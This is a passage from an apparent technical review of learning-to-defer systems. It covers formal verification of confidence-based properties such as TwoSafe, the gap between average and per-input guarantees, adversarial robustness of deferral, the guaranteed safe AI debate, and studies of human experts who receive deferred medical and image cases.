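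A fairness version of the property compares people who differ in a sensitive attribute. For a network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, Marabou found two defendants of different ethnicity who got different predictions, one of them with confidence above 99%. It took almost three hours to prove that no such pair exists above 99.9%. A court relying on this proof would have to send every case with confidence of 99.9% or less to a person.

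### TwoSafe and the option of manual review

The 2024 property is strict because two predictions can violate it even if only one of them is confident. Suppose a network is 95% sure that a photograph shows a dog, and changing a few pixels makes it 60% sure that the photograph shows a cat. This pair violates the property at a threshold of 80%, even though a system that trusted only predictions above 80% would never act on the second one.

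In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker property, which they call symmetric because both predictions have to be confident:

if |x − x′| ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

They call the 2024 version asymmetric and argue that the symmetric version is enough when low-confidence cases go to manual review. If a system keeps only cases with confidence above τ, the symmetric version means that it never gives different answers to two nearly identical cases it keeps, though it may still keep one and defer the other.

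The two properties differ for a network with one input x and the two scores x and 0. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is more than 1.099 away from zero. The two confident regions are about 2.2 apart, so confident inputs within 1.5 of each other always get the same class, and the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails for the same ε, because the network confidently assigns x = 1.1 to the first class but assigns x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, to the second.

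Their tool, TwoSafe, proves either property by running zonotopes through two copies of the network at once and keeping a third zonotope for the difference between the copies. In the two-neuron example, two copies that receive the same input must give the same output. If the verifier bounded each copy separately, the error terms for the unstable neuron would make the bounds allow a difference of up to 0.5. The third zonotope gives the correct difference, 0.

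The two inputs must also stay close to each other. For inputs between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e2 and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e3

The shared variable e1 moves both inputs together, while e2 and e3 each move one input separately by up to 0.05. Athavale and colleagues proved in the proof checker Isabelle that these formulas produce exactly the pairs that lie in the range and differ by at most 0.1. TwoSafe splits the ranges of e1, e2 and e3, so every pair remains in at least one piece. Splitting the input range itself at 0.5 would lose pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51.

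Finally, TwoSafe checks each pair of different classes with a linear program. A confidence above τ requires the top score to lead every other score by more than ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which is 0.41 for τ = 0.6, 2.20 for τ = 0.9 and 4.60 for τ = 0.99. If the bounds rule out the two copies predicting different classes with leads this large, the property holds.

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks:

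- Law predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. It has 4 inputs and 7 hidden neurons.
- LHC classifies particles at CERN, with 16 inputs and 80 ReLU neurons.
- ACAS helps aircraft to avoid collisions. It has 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.
- HAR recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings, using 500 ReLU neurons.

TwoSafe had two hours for each proof. Times in the table are for successful proofs unless it says otherwise:

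| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | Time-out | Time-out |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | Time-out | 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 5.4 s |
| ACAS | 0.001 | 0.6 | Time-out | 6,914 s |
| ACAS | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| ACAS | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | 1.4 to 2.4 s | 6 to 12 s |
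| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | Out of memory | Time-out |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | Time-out | Time-out |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | Time-out | 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s |

The 2024 method could verify only the Law network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

The symmetric property was proved in three cases where the attempt to prove the asymmetric one timed out. Any network with the asymmetric property also has the symmetric one, so the HAR counterexample to the symmetric property at τ = 0.6 shows that the network has neither property at that setting. This settles the asymmetric case on which TwoSafe ran out of memory.

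Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. HAR has more neurons than ACAS and over a hundred times as many inputs, but TwoSafe proved HAR's properties in seconds without any splitting. Proving the symmetric property on ACAS took between 2,838 and 168,798 splits. ACAS has more layers, over which errors in the bounds can build up. HAR's developers also trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

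A higher threshold usually makes a proof easier because fewer inputs count as confident. For ACAS, raising τ from 0.7 to 0.99 cut the time for the asymmetric proof from almost two hours to three minutes. But if the threshold also decides which cases go to a person, a higher τ sends more cases to people. If no input reaches the threshold, the system defers every case and both properties hold trivially.

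Athavale and colleagues checked for this problem by testing whether the centres of their zonotopes reached the required confidence. Some centres did for every network except ACAS, so the ACAS proofs might cover no confident predictions. Those proofs also cover only part of the network's input space. Neither property requires predictions to be right, since a network that confidently gave every input the same wrong label would satisfy both.

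The guarantee for HAR is more substantial. A system that kept only predictions above 90% confidence would never give conflicting answers to two sets of readings that differ by at most ε = 0.01, which is 1/200 of each sensor's range. This holds for every combination of the 561 readings within their normal ranges.

### Rejectors trained together with a classifier

In all this work, the network abstains to resist attacks or defers because its confidence is low. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a formal verification of a rejector trained jointly with a classifier to account for an expert's skill. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats verification and rejector training as separate topics. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) presents attacks on deferral systems and a training method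 that resists them, but its guarantees are consistency theorems, not proofs about particular inputs.

Existing tools should be able to fill this gap for small models. The competition's standard format can already express a violation of the deferral specification: an input in the box where some class score is at least as high as the deferral score. The symmetric property could also be adapted by replacing "confidence above τ" with "highest class score above the deferral score". That condition compares scores directly, so the verifier would not need to approximate softmax.

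Proofs would be more difficult for medical images. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), the rejectors can take 2,048 numbers that a larger network, a ResNet, calculates from each image. That is nearly four times as many inputs as TwoSafe's largest network has. Even a successful proof would cover ranges of these numbers, and a doctor could not tell which images fall within them. A proof about the images themselves would have to cover the ResNet too, and would probably be limited to slight changes around individual images.

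The hospital would also have to choose the regions where its system must defer. In the earlier example, it chose infants because its training data contained so few of them. The verifier could prove that the system sends every infant to the doctor, but not that the doctor would be right. A system that deferred every patient would also meet this specification, so it would be sensible to add a second one listing cases the system must decide itself.

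## What an average guarantee says about a single case

A hospital can obtain two very different promises about the same deferral system. A held-out certificate might show, with 95% confidence, that the system is wrong on at most 13.3% of cases. A formal proof might show that it defers the case of every infant whose measurements lie in a region S. In symbols:

Average guarantee: E[ loss(x, y, m) ] ≤ 0.133

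Per-input guarantee: r(x) = 1 for every x in S

The average runs over patients, their true diagnoses and the expert's answers, so it depends on how common each kind of case is. Mao and colleagues, like the other researchers who study surrogate losses, state their consistency theorems in terms of such averages. The per-input guarantee involves no distribution, so it holds however rare the infants are. But it contains neither the true diagnosis y nor the expert's answer m, so the hospital cannot use it to determine whether anyone will get an infant's diagnosis right.

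An average does apply to the next patient in one sense. Before the staff of the first clinic know anything about that patient, the best rule has an 11.5% chance of getting the case wrong. Once they know the type of case, the chance is 5% for type A, 15% for type B and 40% for type C. A type C patient who heard only the overall figure would badly underestimate the risk.

### A good average and a group that always fails

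Suppose that one patient in 1,000 belongs to a further type, D, and the system is wrong about all of them. This adds only 0.001 to the deferral loss, even if the expert would have been right every time. In a hospital with 100,000 patients a year, it means 100 wrong diagnoses a year. A random test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including no type D patients. A hospital that knew about type D could test those patients separately, but it can't do this for groups that nobody has thought of.

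When inputs are measured on a continuous scale, any single input has probability zero, so changing the system's decision on it doesn't change the average. So no bound on the average, however tight, implies that the system handles a particular input correctly.

An average guarantee can imply a per-input one, at least about routing, if there are only a few possible inputs and all of them are common. In the first clinic, sending type C to the expert would raise the error rate by 10 percentage points on 10% of cases, or 1 point overall. Keeping type B would add 4.5 points overall, and deferring type A would add 3. A system whose error rate is less than 1 point above the best possible must therefore route all three types correctly. The same reasoning fails for X-rays, because hardly any exact image occurs twice.

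### A proof that a useless network can pass

A natural safety requirement is that the system should defer when it is unsure:

if conf(x) ≤ τ, then r(x) = 1, for every x in S

A network that always defers satisfies this for any threshold τ and any region S. In the first clinic, it would be right on 84.5% of cases, the same as the expert alone and 4 points below the best rule. The clinic could rule out this network by also requiring a minimum coverage. But coverage is a share of cases, so the clinic would have to measure it on data.

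A network can also meet the requirement by always reporting high confidence. Suppose that type C patients have one of two conditions, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that the classifier reports these correctly. If its developers multiply all its class scores by ten, its predictions stay the same, but its confidence on type C rises to about 98%. With τ at 75%, the system can now keep every type C case without breaking the requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that a measurable stand-in for safety may track safety in normal conditions but can stop doing so once developers optimise a system for the stand-in.

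The Bayes-optimal rule, however, fails the requirement. It keeps type C at 60% confidence because the expert is right only half the time. A verifier would correctly report a type C patient as a counterexample, even though the system made the best available decision for that patient. To pass with τ at 75%, a system that reports its confidence accurately would have to defer both B and C. Accuracy would then fall from 88.5% to 87.5%, entirely because type C patients' chance of a correct diagnosis would drop from 60% to 50%.

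### The expert is not in the weights

The requirement goes wrong on type C because it leaves out the expert. A better specification would be:

r(x) = 1 exactly when P(m = y | x) ≥ the highest P(y | x), for every x in S

A verifier cannot prove from the network's weights that the right party handles a case, because that depends on how likely the classifier and the expert are to be right, and neither probability is a property of the network. Imagine two hospitals that use identical copies of a system that defers type B patients to a doctor. The classifier would be right for 70% of these patients. The doctor is right for 85% of them at the first hospital and 65% at the second. Any proof from the network's weights holds at both hospitals, but deferring is the right decision only at the first.

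Replacing the unknown probabilities with the network's own scores makes the specification checkable, but can also make it trivial. In the Mozannar–Sontag design, the requirement would become "defer whenever the deferral score is the highest". Every network with this design satisfies that requirement, even before training, because the system uses this rule to decide when to defer.

More useful stand-ins connect the network's outputs to something outside the network. The requirement to defer every infant relies on a person's judgement that the classifier has seen too few infants to be trusted with them. The symmetric property of Athavale and colleagues relies on the assumption that nearly identical cases should get the same answer. A verifier can prove that a network meets either requirement, but only medical knowledge or data can justify the requirement itself.

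Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general difficulty as the lack of a world model, a mathematical description of what happens after the system gives its output. Without one, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, but people usually care about outcomes. The outcome of a deferred case depends on the doctor's answer, so a world model for deferral would have to include the doctor.

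They also point out that safety can be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. The rule "No infant receives a diagnosis without a doctor's review" is precise, and it doesn't require anyone to define a correct diagnosis. But the hospital would then have to check more than the network, since a scheduling program that lost deferred cases could also break the rule.

### Joining a proof to a certificate

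A hospital can combine a proof about routing with data about its doctors. Suppose a verifier has proved that the system defers every case in S. The hospital's records contain 500 cases from S that its doctors diagnosed, with 10 mistakes. The binomial method described earlier gives:

- Proof: r(x) = 1 for every x in S.
- Certificate: with 95% confidence, P(m ≠ y | x in S) ≤ 3.4%.
- Together: with 95% confidence, P(the system is wrong | x in S) ≤ 3.4%.

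The hospital could also get the last line by testing the whole system on the 500 cases. The proof has the advantage that the certificate doesn't depend on the network, so if the supplier retrains the network, the hospital needs a new proof but no new diagnoses. The proof also holds if the mix of infants changes, though the 3.4% may not hold, because the doctors could be worse at the cases that have become more common.

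The hospital now knows that a doctor will see this particular infant and that its doctors are rarely wrong across infants as a group. It does not know how likely the doctor is to be wrong about this infant.

The hospital can also combine proofs and data to cover small changes to the input. For each of 1,000 fresh cases, it runs a verifier that tries to prove that no change of at most ε would alter the routing or, if the system keeps the case, the classifier's answer. A case counts as a failure if the system is wrong or the verifier finds no proof. If the system gets 115 cases wrong and another 50 have no proof, there are 165 failures, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 19%. If small changes don't affect the expert's answers, the hospital can then say with 95% confidence that such a change could produce a wrong answer in at most about 19% of future cases.

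How tight this bound is depends on the verifier. For the abstaining networks of Baharlouei and colleagues, more than half of the images lacked a proof for the pixel changes tested, so the bound would be above 50%.

### Losses for the worst nearby input

Developers can also aim for resistance to small changes during training. The loss then has a worst case inside an average:

E[ highest loss over all x′ within distance γ of x ]

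*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* proves consistency theorems for losses of this kind. In its setting, the classifier and experts are already fixed, and an attacker can slightly alter the rejector's input. The attacker might aim to cause mistakes or to send cases to a chosen expert, who might be paid for each one. The paper assumes that the attack doesn't change the classifier's or experts' answers.

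With one expert, the paper's robust deferral loss is:

L = c_1 · 1{some x′ is deferred} + c_2 · 1{some x′ is kept}

Here c_1 is the cost of the expert's answer and c_2 the cost of the classifier's. Both terms count if a small change can alter the routing. Otherwise only one counts, and L is the ordinary deferral loss. For type B, where the expert is wrong 15% of the time and the classifier 30%, the average loss rises from 0.15 to 0.45 when the routing can be altered. An attacker who always knew which of the two would be wrong could cause that 45% error rate, provided the two are never wrong about the same patient.

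The loss can overstate the danger. When the classifier and the expert are both wrong, it counts two mistakes for one patient. With two experts, the loss can be 1 even if the patient always gets a correct answer. This happens when the classifier and one expert are right, the other expert is wrong, and small changes can only move the case between the two who are right.

Because this loss has jumps, the paper replaces it with a margin loss. A party's term in the margin loss is zero only if that party's score leads all the others by at least ρ for every altered version of the input. With logarithms to base 2, the theorem is:

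excess robust deferral loss ≤ excess margin loss + excess loss of the classifier

Each excess includes a minimizability gap, as in the H-consistency bounds above. The paper multiplies the margin term by log 2, which is 1 in base 2. With natural logarithms, log 2 is about 0.69, which is too small a multiplier. If a rejector always chose a party that was wrong while the other was right, its robust loss would be 1 and its margin loss about 0.69, so the multiplier should be about 1/0.69.

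The theorem requires that, for any single input, the hypothesis class contains a rejector whose scores keep their order and stay at least ρ apart under every small change. This condition is mild, since even a rejector that ignores its input can meet it. Finding one rejector that works for all inputs is harder. Suppose that a blood marker is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that only the classifier is correct for values below 0.5 and only the expert for values above it. Any rejector that uses both must switch between them somewhere, and an attacker who can shift the marker by 0.05 can push nearby patients across the switching point. At least 10% of patients are then exposed to a wrong answer, however flexible the rejector is. The paper treats the gaps as zero for a class with unlimited capacity, which is correct without attacks but not in this example.

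The guarantee is also much weaker for the loss used by SARD, the paper's training method. The margin loss is not convex, so SARD minimises a smooth upper bound on it, made up of a cross-entropy loss and a penalty on how much small changes can move the scores. The theorem for SARD compares this smooth loss with the minimum of the margin loss, which is usually lower than the smooth loss's own minimum. If every patient were type B, the smooth loss could not go below 0.413, while the margin loss could reach 0.15. Even after perfect training, the theorem would guarantee only that the robust loss is within 26 points of the best possible, and the worst rejector would be only 30 points above it.

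The experiments are therefore better evidence for SARD than the theorem is. One used CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, each right 94% of the time on their own classes. The third expert had only a few classes, and the attacker knew it. The table gives the percentage of images the system got right:

| Training | No attack | General attack | Steered to expert 1 | Steered to expert 2 | Steered to expert 3 |
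|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-stage loss | 72.8 | 17.2 | 54.4 | 45.4 | 13.4 |
| SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

SARD loses 5.8 points when there is no attack. Against the general attack, it is better overall only if more than about 15% of cases are attacked. On two other tasks, SARD lost little or nothing without an attack. In predicting house prices, both systems had a typical error of 0.17 without an attack. The worst attack raised this to 0.41 for the ordinary system and 0.18 for SARD. In an object-detection task, the general attack lowered the ordinary system's score from 44.4 to 9.7, and SARD's from 43.9 to 39.0. A stronger attack might do more damage, so none of the results under attack is a proven worst case.

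In *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to classifiers and rejectors trained together, where a small change to the input can alter both the diagnosis and the routing. Their loss uses a separate worst-case change for each possible label and each expert, which gives an upper bound on the damage from any single change. They prove H-consistency bounds for this loss and report better resistance to attacks on image and tabular data, with competitive accuracy on unaltered inputs.

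All these theorems still average over patients. A system could withstand every small change to almost every case and still be wrong about all type D patients, which would add 0.001 to its average loss.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in safety-critical AI systems. Testers may miss serious failures, especially ones that an adversary is looking for. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Relying on test results also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. For comparison, they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

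"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that developers of high-risk systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For deferral, the paper's argument is strongest where someone could profit from manipulating the routing, or where a group is too rare to show up in tests.

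The world model would have to describe the doctor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them. If the set allowed the doctor to give any answer, nobody could prove anything about the diagnoses of deferred patients, so the set has to be narrower. The first clinic's 40 past type B cases give a 95% range of about 74% to 96% for the expert's accuracy. If the clinic knew that its classifier was right on 70% of such cases, it could prove that deferring type B is the better choice for any expert accuracy in that range. But this proof would rest on 40 records and hold with only 95% confidence.

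Uncertainty about the world model also builds up with use. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step per patient and ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 patients.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so about 80% would remain even if verification removed all the software risk. In the first clinic,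 a proof that the routing is perfect would remove none of the errors, because the best rule already routes perfectly and still has an error rate of 11.5%.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can model people and their bodies precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a medical diagnosis system requires a model of human physiology and disease. According to Dickson, one of the most advanced cell simulations as of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A model also needs data about its starting point. For deferral, that would include facts missing from x, such as a patient's use of blood thinners.

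Supporters of the approach answer that a world model can be useful without being exact. In a comment on Dickson's post, Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can itself contain probabilities, so the approach need not promise a failure rate of zero. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the model only has to include everything that could really happen, even if it also includes things that could not. The range of 74% to 96% works this way, because the clinic doesn't need the expert's exact accuracy if the whole range is above 70%. A commenter on the same post asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. Data can provide one for a single number like an error rate, with some chance of being wrong, but nobody has shown how to build one for everything a doctor might notice or overlook in a patient.

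The post also recommends monitoring systems in use and switching to a simpler, trustworthy backup when the data deviate from the model. Monitoring makes sense because the guarantee holds only relative to the model, though one commenter objects that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The backup is a bigger problem for deferral, because the doctor already has that role and no verifier can prove that a doctor is trustworthy. On type C, the doctor is also less accurate than the classifier the backup would replace.

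Dickson raises the further practical problem of how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof covers. A hospital would face this problem whenever its supplier updated the network remotely. The solution proposed in the post is to use cryptography to tie each proof to a specific system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. This could confirm that the hospital is running the verified network, but not that staff act on its deferrals.

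*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their behaviour predictable. A doctor's error rate over 1,000 similar cases can be predictable in this way, even though the doctor's answer about the next patient is not.

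## Studies of real experts who receive deferred cases

The theorems assume that the expert is a fixed predictor. Under this assumption, a doctor is equally likely to be right about a case regardless of how it arrives, which other cases come with it, or the time of day. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions on people, but few used a system that had learned to defer.

### Telling people that a model deferred

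Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images, all of which a model had deferred, and a quarter of the images came with each of four messages:

| Message with the image | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
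| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The notice of deferral alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, so an expert's accuracy can depend on the message as well as the image. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people inferred the images were hard and concentrated more, but the researchers did not time the answers. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, and the notice also helped both.

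A change of 3.5 points would not alter any decision in the first clinic, where the smallest gap between the classifier and the expert is 5 points, for type A. It could reverse the best choice wherever the gap is less than 3.5 points.

The model in this experiment deferred when its score fell between two thresholds. Bondi and colleagues chose the thresholds that made the combined system most accurate on past volunteers' labels, at a deferral rate of about 1%, so the rule accounted for people's accuracy, but only through the model's score. On a mix of all the photographs, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time. The participants did far worse, partly because they were new to the task and partly because Bondi and colleagues picked images so that the model was right on exactly half. Even so, a hospital that used its doctors' overall record to predict their accuracy on deferred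 cases could be badly wrong.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a system closer to the one in the theorems and found no effect of telling people that a model had delegated cases to them. Their model learned to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes and to estimate, from earlier human answers, how likely a person was to classify each photograph correctly. It delegated a photograph when that estimate was higher than its own confidence. The 196 online participants were in three groups. One group classified delegated photographs and knew that a model had chosen them, another classified delegated photographs without knowing this, and a control group classified random photographs.

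Both delegation groups were more accurate than the control group and enjoyed the task more. This is weak evidence that deferral changes people, because the model had picked images that people tend to get right. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants' greater belief in their own ability, but easier images could have raised both confidence and accuracy. Comparing the two delegation groups is a better test because they saw the same kind of images, and the notice made no difference between them.

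The two experiments may not conflict. Bondi and colleagues compared each person's answers under all four messages, which makes small effects easier to detect than a comparison between separate groups. The notice also meant different things, because it suggested a hard image in the Serengeti experiment, while Hemmer and colleagues' model delegated images on which it predicted people would do well.

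### Showing the model's guess

Many systems would pass the model's prediction to the expert along with the case. In the Serengeti experiment, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. If those effects hold in general, showing predictions raises overall accuracy only when the model is right on more than 8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 63% of deferred images. The model was right on 57.7% of all the test images that the rule deferred.

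People relied on the model most when they were unsure. Agreement with its prediction rose by 11.6 points among low-confidence answers and by 4.5 points among high-confidence ones. The participants and the model also tended to fail on the same images. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The model's wrong predictions therefore tended to come on images where people were least able to reject them.

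In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in a simpler task. The 108 participants who gave valid responses decided whether each of 30 short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear and 10 were ambiguous. A pretend assistant always labelled the clear phrases correctly. On the ambiguous ones, it was always right for one group, always wrong for another, and gave no label to the third. Accuracy on the ambiguous phrases was 76% with right labels, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. By the same calculation as before, suggestions would help only if the assistant were right on more than 79% of ambiguous phrases, assuming people would react the same way to an assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

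About half of the participants who saw labels on ambiguous phrases said that the labels had not influenced them, so developers can't rely on experts to report this problem. Participants rated the assistant that abstained almost as trustworthy as the one that was always right, at 5.72 and 5.78 out of 7. Papenmeier and colleagues scripted the assistant's behaviour, so their study tests how people respond to abstention and not how well any routing rule works.

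*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The benefit of context fits the earlier point that experts can use information outside x, and suggests that a system deferring a case should make sure the doctor has that information.

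### When one decision affects another

The derivation of the Bayes-optimal rule assumes that how one case is routed does not affect the expert's accuracy on any other. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, explain how this can fail. In their database of factual statements, 65.4% are true, so someone who is unsure about a random statement should lean towards "true". If a system keeps the clearly true statements, a smaller share of the rest are true, and the same person should lean that way less. Keeping one statement can therefore change human accuracy on another that is deferred.

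Telling people the AI's estimate for each statement can remove this dependence. If people's accuracy depends only on that estimate, the designer can measure their accuracy once for each estimate and then decide, statement by statement, whether to use the person or the machine. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold exactly.

To measure human accuracy, one study had 1,501 online participants check 30 statements each. Participants saw the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true, and they could search the web. When the estimate was 50%, they were right on 62% of statements. When the AI was certain, they spent about 40% less time than when the estimate was 50%, and were less accurate than the AI alone. Overall, they were right on 73.5% of statements, compared with 73.3% if they had simply followed the AI.

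These averages don't show that people did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The resulting policy is a confidence threshold that Agarwal and colleagues set by measuring where people do better. Their plan for the next stage, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 new participants and a comparison of five policies. Every policy's accuracy was within 1.6 points of the prediction. Among the policies that let the AI decide some statements alone, showing people its estimate on the others made no detectable difference.

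The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026. That policy would still send some statements to people, but it would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The participants were members of the public, so professional fact-checkers might improve accuracy more.

### Accuracy over a day and within a session

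Even without a deferral system, an expert's accuracy may vary with time. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) compared 197 mammogram-reading assessments done at different hours. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. It was higher again in the early afternoon and lower after 4 p.m. The time of day had no significant effect on how well readers found cancers. Mou and colleagues cite the late-morning drop in specificity as a reason to model experts whose accuracy changes over time.

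This is weak evidence that individual radiologists tire. Each of the 197 assessments came from a different radiologist, so comparing hours means comparing different people, and the readings took place in a workshop where no patient's care depended on them.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed experts in real practice and found that they improved. They analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme, read by 360 experts who chose their own breaks. As a session went on, the experts asked fewer women to return for more tests:

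| Position since a break of at least 20 minutes | Women recalled | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

The share of cancers that the experts found did not change detectably, so the drop in recalls mostly spared healthy women unnecessary tests. Differences between the women probably do not explain the trend, because in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became more reluctant to recall women rather than better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

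That reluctance can have a downside. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied 2,937,312 readings from Norway and found that both correct and false alarms became less common later in a batch. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, false alarms in the Norwegian data fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, and detected cancers fell by 5%.

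Working at night may be a different problem from working long hours. Among 10,090 body scans read by 32 radiology fellows, 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night readings contained errors that affected later care, according to AuntMinnie's trade news report *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*. Tiredness may not explain the whole difference, because patients scanned at night may also be harder to diagnose.

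Large drops in accuracy within a single session seem to be rare, at least in easy tasks. Mou and colleagues examined the 2,571 people who labelled CIFAR-10H, each of whom classified 200 photographs in a row. Only 18 of them, or 0.7%, were more than 10 points less accurate in the second half than in the first. If everyone had the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance alone would produce about one such drop. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so the carelessness those checks detect does not explain every case. One of these nine fell to about 15% accuracy for some 20 images and then recovered, a lapse that an average over the whole session would hide.

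None of these studies of time involved a deferral system, but such a system could change the conditions they describe. If software kept two thirds of mammograms, experts would have shorter lists and might do more of their reading early in a session, when they recall the most healthy women. Cancer would also be more common in their lists. In the English data, screening found cancer in 0.82% of women. If the software kept none of those cancers, the share in the experts' lists would triple to about 2.5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a theory that people search less and become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. By that theory, a higher share of cancers would make experts more willing to recall women, and their past records would no longer reflect how they read.

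### Deferral tested on clinical records

CoDoC, a system from Google and its partners that decides when to rely on diagnostic software and when to defer to clinicians, has received the most detailed clinical evaluation. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed it for software that a hospital cannot retrain. From past cases, CoDoC estimates how often the software and the clinicians are right at each value of the software's score, for patients with and without the disease. It defers at the scores where clinicians do better, after weighing missed disease against false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues did not train this deferral rule jointly with the classifier, and the rule does not use the image.

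They tested CoDoC on records from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity in the table is the share of cancers found:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers and arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
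| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

In both CoDoC rows, deferred cases went to the usual two readers. With the setting that reduced false alarms, the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. CoDoC also improved on the sensitivity or specificity of every individual reader whose opinions it had not seen in training. This suggests that British readers have enough strengths and weaknesses in common for one rule to work for many of them.

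Deferral did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also trained and tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, using half for each. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three commercial programs but did not improve the two most accurate ones. To see whether a better rule could have helped, they fitted one to the test cases and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores, but even this gained almost nothing. No rule based on those scores could do much better, though a rejector that examined the X-rays themselves might.

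The clinicians in these tests had made their decisions years earlier, as part of their ordinary caseload. The results show that real experts' mistakes can be predictable enough for deferral to help, which many benchmarks assume. The tests did not measure whether the experts would make the same decisions if they saw only the deferred cases. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical when it announced the work.

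*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) uses a decision model to choose between a neural network and a radiologist when grading liver scarring. On the test sets, this reduced the number of radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the network was better at recognising early scarring, the kind of difference that learning to defer can exploit.

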